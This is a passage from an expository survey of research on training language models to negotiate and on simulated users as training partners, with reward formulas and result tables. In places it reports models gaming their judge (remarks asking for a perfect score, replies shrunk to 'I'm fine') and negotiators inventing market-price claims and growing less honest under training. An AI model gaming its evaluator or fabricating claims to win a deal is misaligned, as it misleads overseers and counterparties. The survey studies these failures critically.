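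Larger models can have the same problem. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, four leading models almost always reached a deal when buying a product but captured almost none of the available savings for their user. Telling them to push for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 and barely changed GPT-4.1's.

Hua and colleagues blame these mistakes on training that rewards agreeableness, as ratings of single replies tend to do. This is plausible, but all of the models had such training, so the results can't isolate its effect. A model that had never learned to haggle might make the same mistakes.

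### Six games and their rewards

The model receives one reward, between 0 and 1, at the end of each game. Lewis and colleagues used Deal-or-No-Deal in 2017, and Calendar and Marketplace come from Microsoft's benchmark.

| Game | What the two sides decide | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | Who gets which books, hats and balls | Points out of 10, adjusted for difficulty |
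| CaSiNo | How two campers share food, water and firewood | Points out of 36, adjusted for difficulty |
| Job Interview | Salary, holiday, position, workplace and company | Value of the contract, adjusted for difficulty |
| Craigslist | The price of a listed item | Share of the gap between the listing price and the buyer's target |
| Marketplace | The price of a product | Share of the gap between the two sides' private limits |
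| Calendar | The time of a meeting | Where the chosen time falls between the user's worst and best available times |

The price games have the simplest rewards. If a seller lists an item at $275 and the buyer's target is $209, a sale at $250 gives the buyer a reward of (275 − 250) / (275 − 209), or about 0.38, and the seller the other 0.62.

The first three games in the table need an adjustment because some scenarios are harder than others. If the two sides want different things, both can do well, but if they want the same things, even a skilled negotiator may have to settle for half. Hua and colleagues therefore compare the model's raw result, z, with a reference result, m, that represents a good and fair deal in that scenario. The reward is

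r = [σ((z − m)/T) − σ(−m/T)] / [σ((1 − m)/T) − σ(−m/T)], with T = 0.2

Here σ is the S-shaped function that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The rest of the formula stretches the curve so that it maps a raw result of 0 to 0 and a raw result of 1 to 1.

Suppose the model gets a raw result of 0.6. If the reference is 0.5, the reward is

(σ(0.5) − σ(−2.5)) / (σ(2.5) − σ(−2.5)) = (0.622 − 0.076) / (0.924 − 0.076) ≈ 0.64

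If the reference is 0.7, the same result earns

(σ(−0.5) − σ(−3.5)) / (σ(1.5) − σ(−3.5)) = (0.378 − 0.029) / (0.818 − 0.029) ≈ 0.44

The curve is steepest at the reference. With a reference of 0.5, improving the raw result from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.14 to the reward, while improving it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.05.

In Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, the reference is the model's best result among divisions of the items that meet two conditions. The division must be Pareto-optimal, meaning no other division would help one side without hurting the other, and neither side may prefer the other's share. A program finds these by checking every possible division. In Job Interview, the reference comes from the contract that is best for whichever side does worse.

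Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a ball and a hat. Ann values the ball at 8 points and the hat at 2, and Ben values them the other way round. The fair and efficient deal gives Ann the ball and Ben the hat, so each gets 8 points and Ann's reference is 0.8. This deal earns her a reward of 0.68. If she talks Ben into giving up the hat too, her reward rises to 1, although Ben gets nothing and their combined points fall from 16 to 10. The formula uses a fair deal to measure difficulty, but it gives the model a higher reward for taking more than its fair share.

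### Six specialists and GPT-5.5

Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on each game and tested it on new scenarios of that game.

| Game | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
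| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

The trained copies' average is close to the averages of GPT-4.1 (0.625), GPT-5.1 (0.619) and GPT-5.2. Almost half of the total improvement came from Marketplace.

In the two price games, the model needed imitation training before reward training. The untrained Craigslist buyer opened below its target in 3 per cent of games. Imitation raised that share to 71 per cent, and reward training then raised it to 78 per cent and made the buyer concede more slowly. In one scenario with a $275 item and a $209 target, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150, then $165, refused $250 and settled at $190.

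Reward training doesn't always make a model bargain harder. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found that imitation roughly doubled the share of the available gains that their models captured but led to fewer deals. Reward training brought the number of deals back up but reduced the share of gains captured. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

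GPT-5.5 beat the specialists' average by 0.089 without Hua and colleagues' training, which weakens the case that a model needs special negotiation training to act firmly for its user. OpenAI's general training may have included something similar, so the result doesn't show that interaction is unnecessary. The specialists matched GPT-5.5 in Job Interview and nearly did so in Deal-or-No-Deal, and a 4-billion-parameter model is much cheaper to run. The main practical benefit of the training may therefore be a small model that negotiates about as well as a slightly older large model. Hua and colleagues didn't train a large model, so it is unclear whether their training would improve GPT-5.5.

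In other studies, specialised models outperformed leading general ones. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained Google's Gemma 4 models to sell in negotiations over seven to ten contract terms. Their 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.601, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra, but it had already outscored both before training, at 0.525. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also report that a trained 30-billion-parameter buyer outperformed models more than ten times its size. Early in training, the buyer's opening offers became so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. It later learned to combine low offers with persuasion.

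Rankings like these depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4.1 captured almost nothing for its user in Microsoft's original marketplace test but scored 0.804 in Hua and colleagues' adaptation. The model was the same, so a difference that large must come from the opponents, the interface or the scenarios.

### What carries over between the games

Hua and colleagues also tested each specialist on the five games it had not trained on.

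| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Job Interview | Craigslist | Marketplace | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the games | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.479 | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.301 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.656 | 0.491 | 0.481 | 0.282 | 0.150 | 0.370 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 | 0.503 | 0.463 | 0.309 | 0.168 | 0.331 |
| Job Interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.594 | 0.328 | 0.161 | 0.373 |
| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | 0.447 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.266 |
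| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.838 | 0.268 |
| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.311 | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.540 |

Training on either price game substantially raised the score on the other. Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score by 0.317, and Marketplace training raised the Craigslist score by 0.184. The two games are almost the same, however, and training on either one helped little on other games. Craigslist training has the best average effect on other games, at +0.050, but that average would be slightly negative without Marketplace.

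Training on Job Interview helped more widely, raising scores in four of the other five games, by at most 0.072. A good contract in that game depends on conceding minor issues to win important ones, which also helps when dividing camping supplies. Several of the smaller changes in the table are no larger than the variation between repeated tests.

Some training lowered scores in Job Interview. The Marketplace specialist fell from 0.479 to 0.371, and the Calendar specialist fell to 0.311. Calendar training teaches a model to turn down feasible meetings and hold out for a better time. That habit may hurt it in a negotiation over five issues, where reaching an agreement usually requires compromise. If training had mainly improved a general understanding of other people, there would probably be fewer drops like these.

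### Merging the specialists

A user would rather have one good negotiator than six specialists, so Hua and colleagues tried two ways of combining the specialists' skills in one model. Both started from a model already trained to imitate good Craigslist bargaining.

In cascade training, the model is trained with rewards on one game at a time. Training on later games can erase what the model learned from earlier ones, so the researchers used the table of transfer effects to choose the order. They put Calendar first, where it could do the least damage, and Craigslist directly before Marketplace. They put Job Interview last because training on other games tended to weaken the model's performance on it. The final model averaged 0.627, slightly more than the six specialists. A random order gave 0.584, and a deliberately bad order gave 0.562.

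Calendar improved the most. The merged model scored 0.742, compared with 0.540 for the Calendar specialist and 0.702 for GPT-5.5. The Calendar validation score kept rising during the CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal stages, even though neither involved meetings.

The advantage of the planned order is less certain than it appears from the scores. Each test used ten scenarios per game, and although Hua and colleagues repeated the tests, they report only one training sequence for each order. Two training runs using the same method can produce very different results, as they did in the hidden-role games.

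The other approach works much like self-distillation, but with the specialists as teachers. The merged model plays a game, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the specialist for that game. After only 60 updates, its average rose from 0.460 to 0.597.

The researchers dropped CaSiNo from this training because the specialist scored 0.503, barely above the starting model's 0.502. They also had the model practise more on games in which it was still far behind its teacher, but this made little difference. Equal practice on the remaining five games gave an average of 0.594.

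### Predicting the other side's next move

A reward for the final deal doesn't specify how a model should reason about the other side. In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues had the model write down its reasoning in three parts, called infer, act and anticipate. It infers what the other side wants, chooses a move and predicts the response. The experiment covered the four games other than Calendar and Marketplace.

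Asking the untrained model to do this lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353 and cut its Job Interview score by more than half. The researchers then trained copies of the model to imitate GPT-5.2's moves, either alone or together with this reasoning. Copies that learned only the moves averaged 0.500, and copies that also learned the reasoning averaged 0.546. The reasoning helped in all four games, most of all in Craigslist. This experiment used no reward training, so the improvement came from imitation.

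The untrained model identified the other side's preferences 61.8 per cent of the time but predicted the next move only about 54 per cent of the time. Training on the reasoning raised accuracy on moves by roughly 30 percentage points and accuracy on preferences to between 63 and 71 per cent. Among the trained models, those that predicted moves better also negotiated better, while accuracy on preferences had little relation to negotiation results.

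This correlation has other possible explanations. Accuracy about preferences didn't vary much, so its relationship with anything else would be harder to detect. Firm bargaining may also make the other side easier to predict, since a buyer who opens with a very low offer can safely expect a refusal. A better test would be to train some models only to infer preferences and others only to predict moves.

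Still, other studies found that knowing what the other side wants is not enough. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate the purchase of a car and sometimes gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. The models took in this information early and accurately. But when only the seller had the list, the seller used it to accommodate the buyer, so the buyer did better and the seller did worse. Requiring the models to plan what to concede and what to ask for in return before each offer didn't make the final deals more efficient.

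Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found the same thing with prices in *Used Car Salesbots?*. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and both sides knew each other's limits, the seller captured 48 per cent of the available gain. The seller's share fell to 29 per cent when only the seller knew both limits, and rose to 68 per cent when only the buyer did. The less informed side tended to open with an ambitious offer, and the better informed side tended to concede.

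Prompting a model to think about its partner has worked elsewhere. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, asked models in SOTOPIA to describe both characters' mental states before speaking. On the hard scenarios, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's goal score from 5.26 to 5.86 and its relationship score from 0.58 to 2.17. Further training on the most successful mental states and replies raised the goal score to 6.32. Attention to a partner's wishes can easily help the partner more than the model. This may explain the different results, since Hwang and colleagues averaged both characters' scores, whereas Hua and colleagues counted only what one side got.

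### Hard bargaining or understanding

This kind of training may teach a model to be stubborn without teaching it to understand anyone, and much of the evidence fits that explanation. In Craigslist, Marketplace and Calendar, the two sides' interests are directly opposed, and these games account for about 84 per cent of the specialists' total improvement. The Marketplace buyer's average opening offer fell from 96 to 36 per cent of the most it would pay. A simple script with no model of the seller's thinking could open low, concede slowly and never mention its limit. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that they did not test such a script, which would have shown how much of their sellers' scores a fixed strategy could achieve.

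Some changes look more like social reasoning. The trained Marketplace buyer almost never revealed its limit, as a negotiator would if it kept track of what the seller didn't know. In CaSiNo, the trained model protected the supplies it needed most and conceded others, and it became both firmer and more polite. But a model can choose which supplies to protect by knowing only its own priorities, whereas finding the best exchange also requires working out the other side's.

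Joint gains would be better evidence of that. Ann and Ben's combined points rise from 10 to 16 if each gets the item they prefer, and they can find this deal only if each learns what the other wants. Language models often miss such deals. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of models reached agreement 96.2 per cent of the time, but only 0.7 per cent of their agreements were Pareto-optimal, and the average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value.

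Hua and colleagues did not report joint gains or what the other side received. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the two shares of any deal within the price range add up to 1, so a better price for one side is always worse for the other. The trained Calendar model booked a meeting in 74 per cent of games, compared with 92 per cent for a model without Calendar training, so more of the people asking for a meeting got none. In the other three games, the trained model's higher scores could come from better exchanges, from a smaller share for the other side, or from both. Hua and colleagues could find out which, because the software has both sides' values in these games.

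Tabacof and Joglekar did measure both sides, although they rewarded only the seller. They trained each model with two learning rates, which set how much each update changes the model. Each side is scored from 0 to 1, and the figures below are changes from the untrained model.

| Trained seller | Seller | Buyer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, lower rate | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31B, lower rate | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
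| 12B, higher rate | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B, higher rate | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

With the lower rate, the sellers' gains came almost entirely from the buyers, while with the higher rate about half of the gain was new value. Rewarding a model for one side's gains can therefore teach it to find better deals for both sides, but the model can also reach nearly the same score by taking more from the other side. The researchers trained each version only once, so the difference between the two rates may not be reliable.

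Honesty is a separate concern. After Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyer learned from examples, the share of its messages citing market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7 to 29.6 per cent. The game gives the buyer no such information, so it made up at least some of these claims. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation but don't measure how often the model said something false. The increase happened during imitation, before reward training, though a reward based only on price doesn't penalize false claims.

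Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit and had GPT-5.2 rate its honesty from 0 to 4. Its honesty fell by 0.35 points when it trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when it trained as a seller. In one version, the trained seller's average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money on average. When one model trained in both roles, it closed fewer deals with itself, and the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the available gain.

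They also had the models exchange only offers, without messages. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on what the buyer said. The trained seller still got high prices, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63 to 2.5 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the buyer had learned to exploit the messages, which takes some social skill, while the seller relied on aggressive offers. Both models had also become less honest during training.

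None of these rewards accounts for what happens after the deal. Microsoft notes that an assistant that pushes too hard over a meeting with a senior executive may damage a relationship its user values, and that compromise is sometimes the right outcome. Hwang and colleagues' training comes closer to rewarding compromise because it selects conversations by the average of both characters' goal scores, although a judge model supplies those scores. Averaging Ann and Ben's points in the same way would favour the deal that gives each of them 8 over one that gives Ann 10 and Ben nothing.

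## How closely simulated partners resemble people

Scoring a negotiation by its result removes the need for a judge model, but the partner is still simulated. In most of the training described so far, a language model played the customer, the villager or the other negotiator, so the trained model learned what works on language models. Lewis and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017, when their negotiator easily beat its training partner but did slightly worse against people than it had before the reward training.

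Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, explain that a model gets practice only in the situations its partner's replies lead to. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. A language model playing a user is more predictable, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of the behaviour it will meet later.

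Suppose a simulated Sam always responds to the room number by asking whether the meeting still starts at three. The assistant then corrects him and he arrives on time. The short reply earns a reward of 1, the same as the longer reply that mentions the new time, so training doesn't teach the assistant to prefer the longer one. If only one real person in ten checks the time, the short reply would earn an average reward of 0.1, and an assistant with a perfect training score could still make most people late.

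Simulated partners may know too much, be too polite and predictable, or be too similar to one another. Making a partner's manners more realistic won't help if it has access to information it shouldn't have, and a realistic average customer can't represent the full range of customers.

### Partners that know too much

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of what happens when models can see information that should be private to each character. The researchers ran SOTOPIA scenarios in three arrangements. In the first, two agents each saw only their own character's goal and secrets. In the second, the two agents could also see each other's. In the third, a single model saw everything and wrote the whole conversation as a script. Each model produced 450 conversations in each arrangement, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their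 goals.

| Arrangement | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Separate agents, shared information | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writes both sides | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Sharing the information closed about a third of the gap between separate agents and scripts for GPT-3.5, and almost nine tenths of it for Mixtral. The rest must come from something else about writing both sides, such as a scriptwriter's ability to decide that a buyer says yes. In a bargaining task, 94 per cent of the scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30 per cent of the conversations between separate agents, which tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

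In another task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. On average, the scripts first mentioned the shared friend's name 13 per cent of the way through the conversation, compared with 39 per cent for separate agents. In one script, a guest with five friends to choose from asks "do you know Jacob?", and Jacob is the friend they share.

Zhou, Su and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 to imitate 1,252 scripts and tested it as a separate agent. Its goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, still well below the scripts' 8.44. After training, 93 per cent of its bargaining conversations ended in a sale, which the researchers attribute more to an agreeable style than to negotiating skill. They report that it barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to guess one name early, but it could not see the other guest's list and guessed Chris, then Demetrius.

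Training on the scripts made the model sound more natural. Nine graduate students compared pairs of conversations and found the scripts more natural than the original separate agents' conversations, but they didn't clearly prefer the scripts to the trained model's conversations. Anyone who chooses training data by how natural it sounds could therefore pick conversations that teach a tactic no real person could use.

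The remedy is to give each side only its own information, as SOTOPIA normally does. But a partner that starts with the right information may still reveal it too easily. A simulated customer usually has the whole task in its prompt and may give its name, email address, order number and purchase date in its first message. A real customer is more likely to say she needs help with a return and wait for questions.

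### Partners that are too polite and predictable

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these comparisons between simulated and real users. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

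GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its turns, compared with 15.3 per cent for people. Only 1.0 per cent of its turns were short, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's. It also changed its approach more than twice as often as people did, such as by offering an email address when something else had failed, whereas people were more likely to complain. Most general-purpose simulators overstated the agent's performance. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent of the time with simulated customers.

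The researchers combined their measurements into an index of resemblance from 0 to 100. For each habit, it compares the simulator's rate, M, with people's rate, H:

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's match score for politeness is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The index averages these scores with measures of task success and of how customers rated the agent afterwards. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

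Telling the model to be ruder and less forthcoming may not solve this. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human side of the comparison is also somewhat artificial because the participants were playing customers. Someone who is paid to ask for a refund may be more patient than someone who needs the money, so the real gap in politeness could be larger.

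### Partners that are too much alike

The resemblance index compares averages, so it can miss a lack of variety. If 15 per cent of people were always polite and the rest never were, a simulator that made every customer polite 15 per cent of the time would match them perfectly on the index. An assistant trained with it would never meet a customer who was curt from start to finish.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared groups of users. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, to carry out τ-bench shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though the second figure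 comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Simulated customers also predicted the agent's success with people less accurately for some groups than for others. The researchers sorted 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty and, at each level, compared the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with people. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

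Part of these gaps may be a statistical artefact. The researchers assigned the levels using five simulated runs per task, and when the agent failed all five, it may have been partly through bad luck. The agent should therefore succeed on some of these tasks in any new set of conversations, and it did succeed on 30.8 per cent of them with people in the United States. This can't explain the difference between dialect groups, because both groups used the same tasks and levels.

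The choice of simulator also affected the agent's success rate. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. Using several models as partners would add some variety, but the models may not differ from one another in the ways people do.

### Training a simulator with comments

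Training a model specifically to simulate people is one way to get better partners. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called DITTO on written comments as well as scores. A comment can point out, for example, that a simulated customer was too polite.

DITTO writes a draft, and a judge model returns a score and a comment. DITTO then revises the draft with the comment in its prompt. Training compares the scores of all drafts and revisions for the same situation, using the group method described earlier for hidden-role games. If two drafts score 2 and 4 and their revisions score 6 and 8, both revisions are above the average of 5, so training makes them more probable in response to the original prompt, without the comment. A separate update trains the model to use comments better.

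The researchers compared DITTO with its starting model (an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3), with the same model trained on scores alone, and with GPT-5.4. Over ten tasks, the starting model averaged 0.533, GPT-5.4 0.663, the model trained on scores 0.678, and DITTO 0.726. Training on scores thus accounted for three quarters of DITTO's improvement over the starting model, and the comments accounted for the rest. The comments helped most on tasks such as choosing the message that a particular person would write. DITTO also kept its characters' secrets better in SOTOPIA, but it did slightly worse than the model trained on scores on two of the ten tasks.

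It is less clear that DITTO became more like a person. Three of the tasks test theory of mind, where a higher score can mean that the model makes fewer mistakes than people do. SOTOPIA rewards characters for getting what they want, although real people often fail to. A more relevant task is predicting which wrong answer a student with a given misconception would choose. DITTO scored 0.560 on it, compared with 0.580 for training on scores alone. Some tasks use recorded human conversations, but GPT-5-nano did most of the judging, and the main comparisons involved no live human partners.

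### A model built from human conversation

Assistants imitate customers poorly, partly because they are trained to be helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, therefore started from a Qwen3 model that had only been pretrained. They continued its training on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chat logs, online discussions and psychology experiments. Many of these lacked any description of the speakers, so a language model wrote one, using only the first 60 per cent of each conversation so that the description would not reveal the ending.

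This stage alone made the model's messages about as long as people's, while a comparison model trained on general instructions wrote roughly twice as much. The stage also more than halved the rate of openings such as "I'd be happy to". The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of 23 tasks, and the main model learned to imitate the specialists' best responses.

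The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6 across the tasks, compared with 65.2 for GPT-5.5 and 65.5 for Claude Opus 4.7. It had scored 26.9 after pretraining alone and 41.1 after training on additional human conversations. It was strongest at conversation and social interaction and weaker at theory-of-mind questions, which may matter less for a simulated customer than for an assistant.

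Most of these scores are weak evidence of realism, because the same judge model scored the open-ended tasks in training and in testing. Training could easily exploit that judge. In up to a quarter of SOTOPIA conversations at one stage, characters made remarks aimed at the judge, such as declaring that their relationship deserved a perfect score. In another set of tasks, the judge subtracted points for errors, and the model learned to say little more than "I'm fine". The researchers nearly eliminated the remarks to the judge by detecting and penalizing them, and stopped the very short replies by changing the scoring rules.

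A better test compared the model with the people recorded in the τ-bench study, whose conversations it had not trained on. The model scored 93.2 on reactions to the agent, such as complaining or changing approach, while people scored 93.5 when compared with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 remained slightly ahead on the overall index. The reaction score counts certain words and phrases across the whole conversation, so it shows that the model complained about as often as people did, but not that it did so at the same moments or for the same reasons.

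### Learning from users who want different things

In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to make an assistant learn better from a varied group of simulated users. They wrote 128 characters with 32 kinds of hidden preference. One character is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She says she feels worn out, and her hidden preference is for someone to listen. If the assistant offers advice, she gives shorter answers and withdraws. The assistant has to work out this preference from her behaviour, because only the simulated user and the judge can see it.

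Ordinary group training has trouble with such a mixture. Suppose two users both want to be listened to. Two conversations with the first user score 0.50 and 0.52, and two with the second score 0.20 and 0.80. If training divides each score's difference from that user's mean by that user's standard deviation, the better conversation with each user gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1. A gap of 0.02, which may be noise in the judge's scoring, then counts as much as a gap of 0.60.

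The new method still compares each conversation with the average for that user, but it divides the difference by a standard deviation taken across all users with the same kind of preference. In the example this standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages become roughly ±0.05 for the first user and ±1.41 for the second. The model therefore learns mostly from the second user's conversations, where the difference is likely to be meaningful.

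On 100 new characters, the method satisfied the hidden preference in 63.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 54.6 per cent for ordinary group training and 38.5 per cent for a method that used one standard deviation for everybody. Each figure comes from one training run. Claude Sonnet 4 played every user and judged the results. No real people took part, and the researchers list the lack of human validation as a limitation. Their method may help an assistant cope with varied users, but the variety comes from one model's ideas of how different people talk.

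### Assistants tested with real people

A simulator's resemblance to people matters here mainly because it affects what an assistant learns from it. The direct test is to train an assistant with simulated users and then test it with real ones. Suh and colleagues point out that earlier studies generally tested an assistant with the same kind of simulator used in its training.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) ran a human trial in *CollabLLM*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. To score a reply, they simulated the next few turns and measured whether the user's task went well, how much the user had to read and write, and how engaging the conversation was.

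Next, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original Llama model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. It also did better than the original model prompted to ask more questions, which some people found repetitive. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

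This is good evidence that training an assistant with a simulated user can help real users. It doesn't show how much the simulator's realism mattered, because the assistants also differed in whether they had received any reward training.

Suh and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the same judges and method, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to role-play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real users had written in WildChat. The researchers then recruited 283 people, who each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn.

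| Assistant trained with | Judges' score with role-playing user | Judges' score with fine-tuned user | People's preference over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator (the original) | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the judges' score by 20 points, but people liked the resulting assistant no more than the original. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to both the original and the other trained assistant (57.3 per cent). The margins are modest, but the error ranges exclude 50 per cent. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator revealed part of the problem, because the assistant trained with the role-playing user scored almost 10 points less than the one trained with the fine-tuned user. But it still scored 12 points more than the original, even though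 people liked the two equally.

The researchers improved the role-playing user by starting each conversation with a real user's message and by adding personalities such as an impatient user. In an automated test based on real conversations, these changes raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original from 55.4 to 61.3 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for training with the fine-tuned user. A larger role-playing model brought no clear further gain, while a larger fine-tuned one raised the rate to 75.0 per cent. A stronger model probably writes more fluent messages, but fluency doesn't make them more like a real user's.

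CollabLLM's success shows that a role-playing user can be useful. Its simulator, reward and assistant all differed from those of Suh and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain why people noticed an improvement in CollabLLM's trial but not in the other.

The results also conflict with the τ-bench rankings in one respect. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator that also learned from WildChat users, scored only 62.0 on the resemblance index, below many models that had only been told to play a customer. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Yet Suh and colleagues trained a simulator in much the same way, and it was the best training partner in their study. Customer service requires a simulator to follow detailed instructions, while open conversation depends more on sounding like a user, so a simulator could be good at one and bad at the other. These two studies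 don't show whether the index predicts how useful a simulator will be for training.

Both human trials used writing tasks, in which the assistant and the person have the same goal. The trials don't show whether a model that learned to bargain with simulated sellers would do well against real ones, who can lie, lose patience or walk away. A trial like the one by Suh and colleagues could test this, and whether OdysSim's closer match to human behaviour makes it a better training partner.

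## What carries over to new tasks and partners

The two trials with people tested assistants on the kind of writing they had practised in training. In everyday use, an assistant also encounters problems and people that were not part of its training. Researchers use the term "transfer" for cases where something it learned in training still helps with these new problems and people.

Suppose training has taught an office assistant to warn people that their meeting has moved if they missed the announcement. A test of whether this skill transfers could change any of four things.

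| What is new | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Another person misses another change of time | The model learned more than its particular training examples |
| The answer format | The model has to list everyone who missed the announcement | It can use what it knows about people's knowledge in a different way |
| The kind of task | A customer is about to buy a car with a fault she hasn't noticed | The skill isn't limited to meetings |
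| The partner | Sam answers curtly, or insists that he already knows the time | The model doesn't depend on the habits of its training partners |

A crude rule can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. An assistant that adds the meeting time to every reply would do well on new instances, but the habit wouldn't help it list who missed the announcement or warn the customer about the car.

In the experiments with hidden-role games and negotiations, training helped mainly with closely related games.

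### Reward training on theory-of-mind questions

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested transfer with one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three sets of questions. Hi-ToM has program-written stories about people moving objects between rooms, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories chosen to be hard for language models. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set, each pair of sets, and all three together, seven mixes in all. Each correct answer earned 1 point, and following the required format earned another 0.1.

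They then tested every copy on twelve tasks. Some used new material from the training sets. Others came from OpenToM, which no copy had trained on. The rest used FANToM's conversations with a new answer format, listing everyone who knew a fact. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the seven mixes.

| Training | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
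| None, answering directly | 40.6 | 20.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| None, reasoning step by step | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training greatly improved scores on the datasets it covered but barely changed scores on the others. Across all seven training mixes, OpenToM scores stayed between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, while the untrained model scored 59.2 when it reasoned before answering. The model trained on FANToM answered more than 90 per cent of that dataset's two-choice questions correctly, but did slightly worse than the untrained model at listing who knew what in the same kind of conversation.

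The rise from 20.5 to 91.5 per cent on FANToM may also look more impressive than it is. Guessing between two answers should score about 50 per cent, so the untrained model must have been strongly biased towards the wrong one. Reversing that bias could account for part of the gain.

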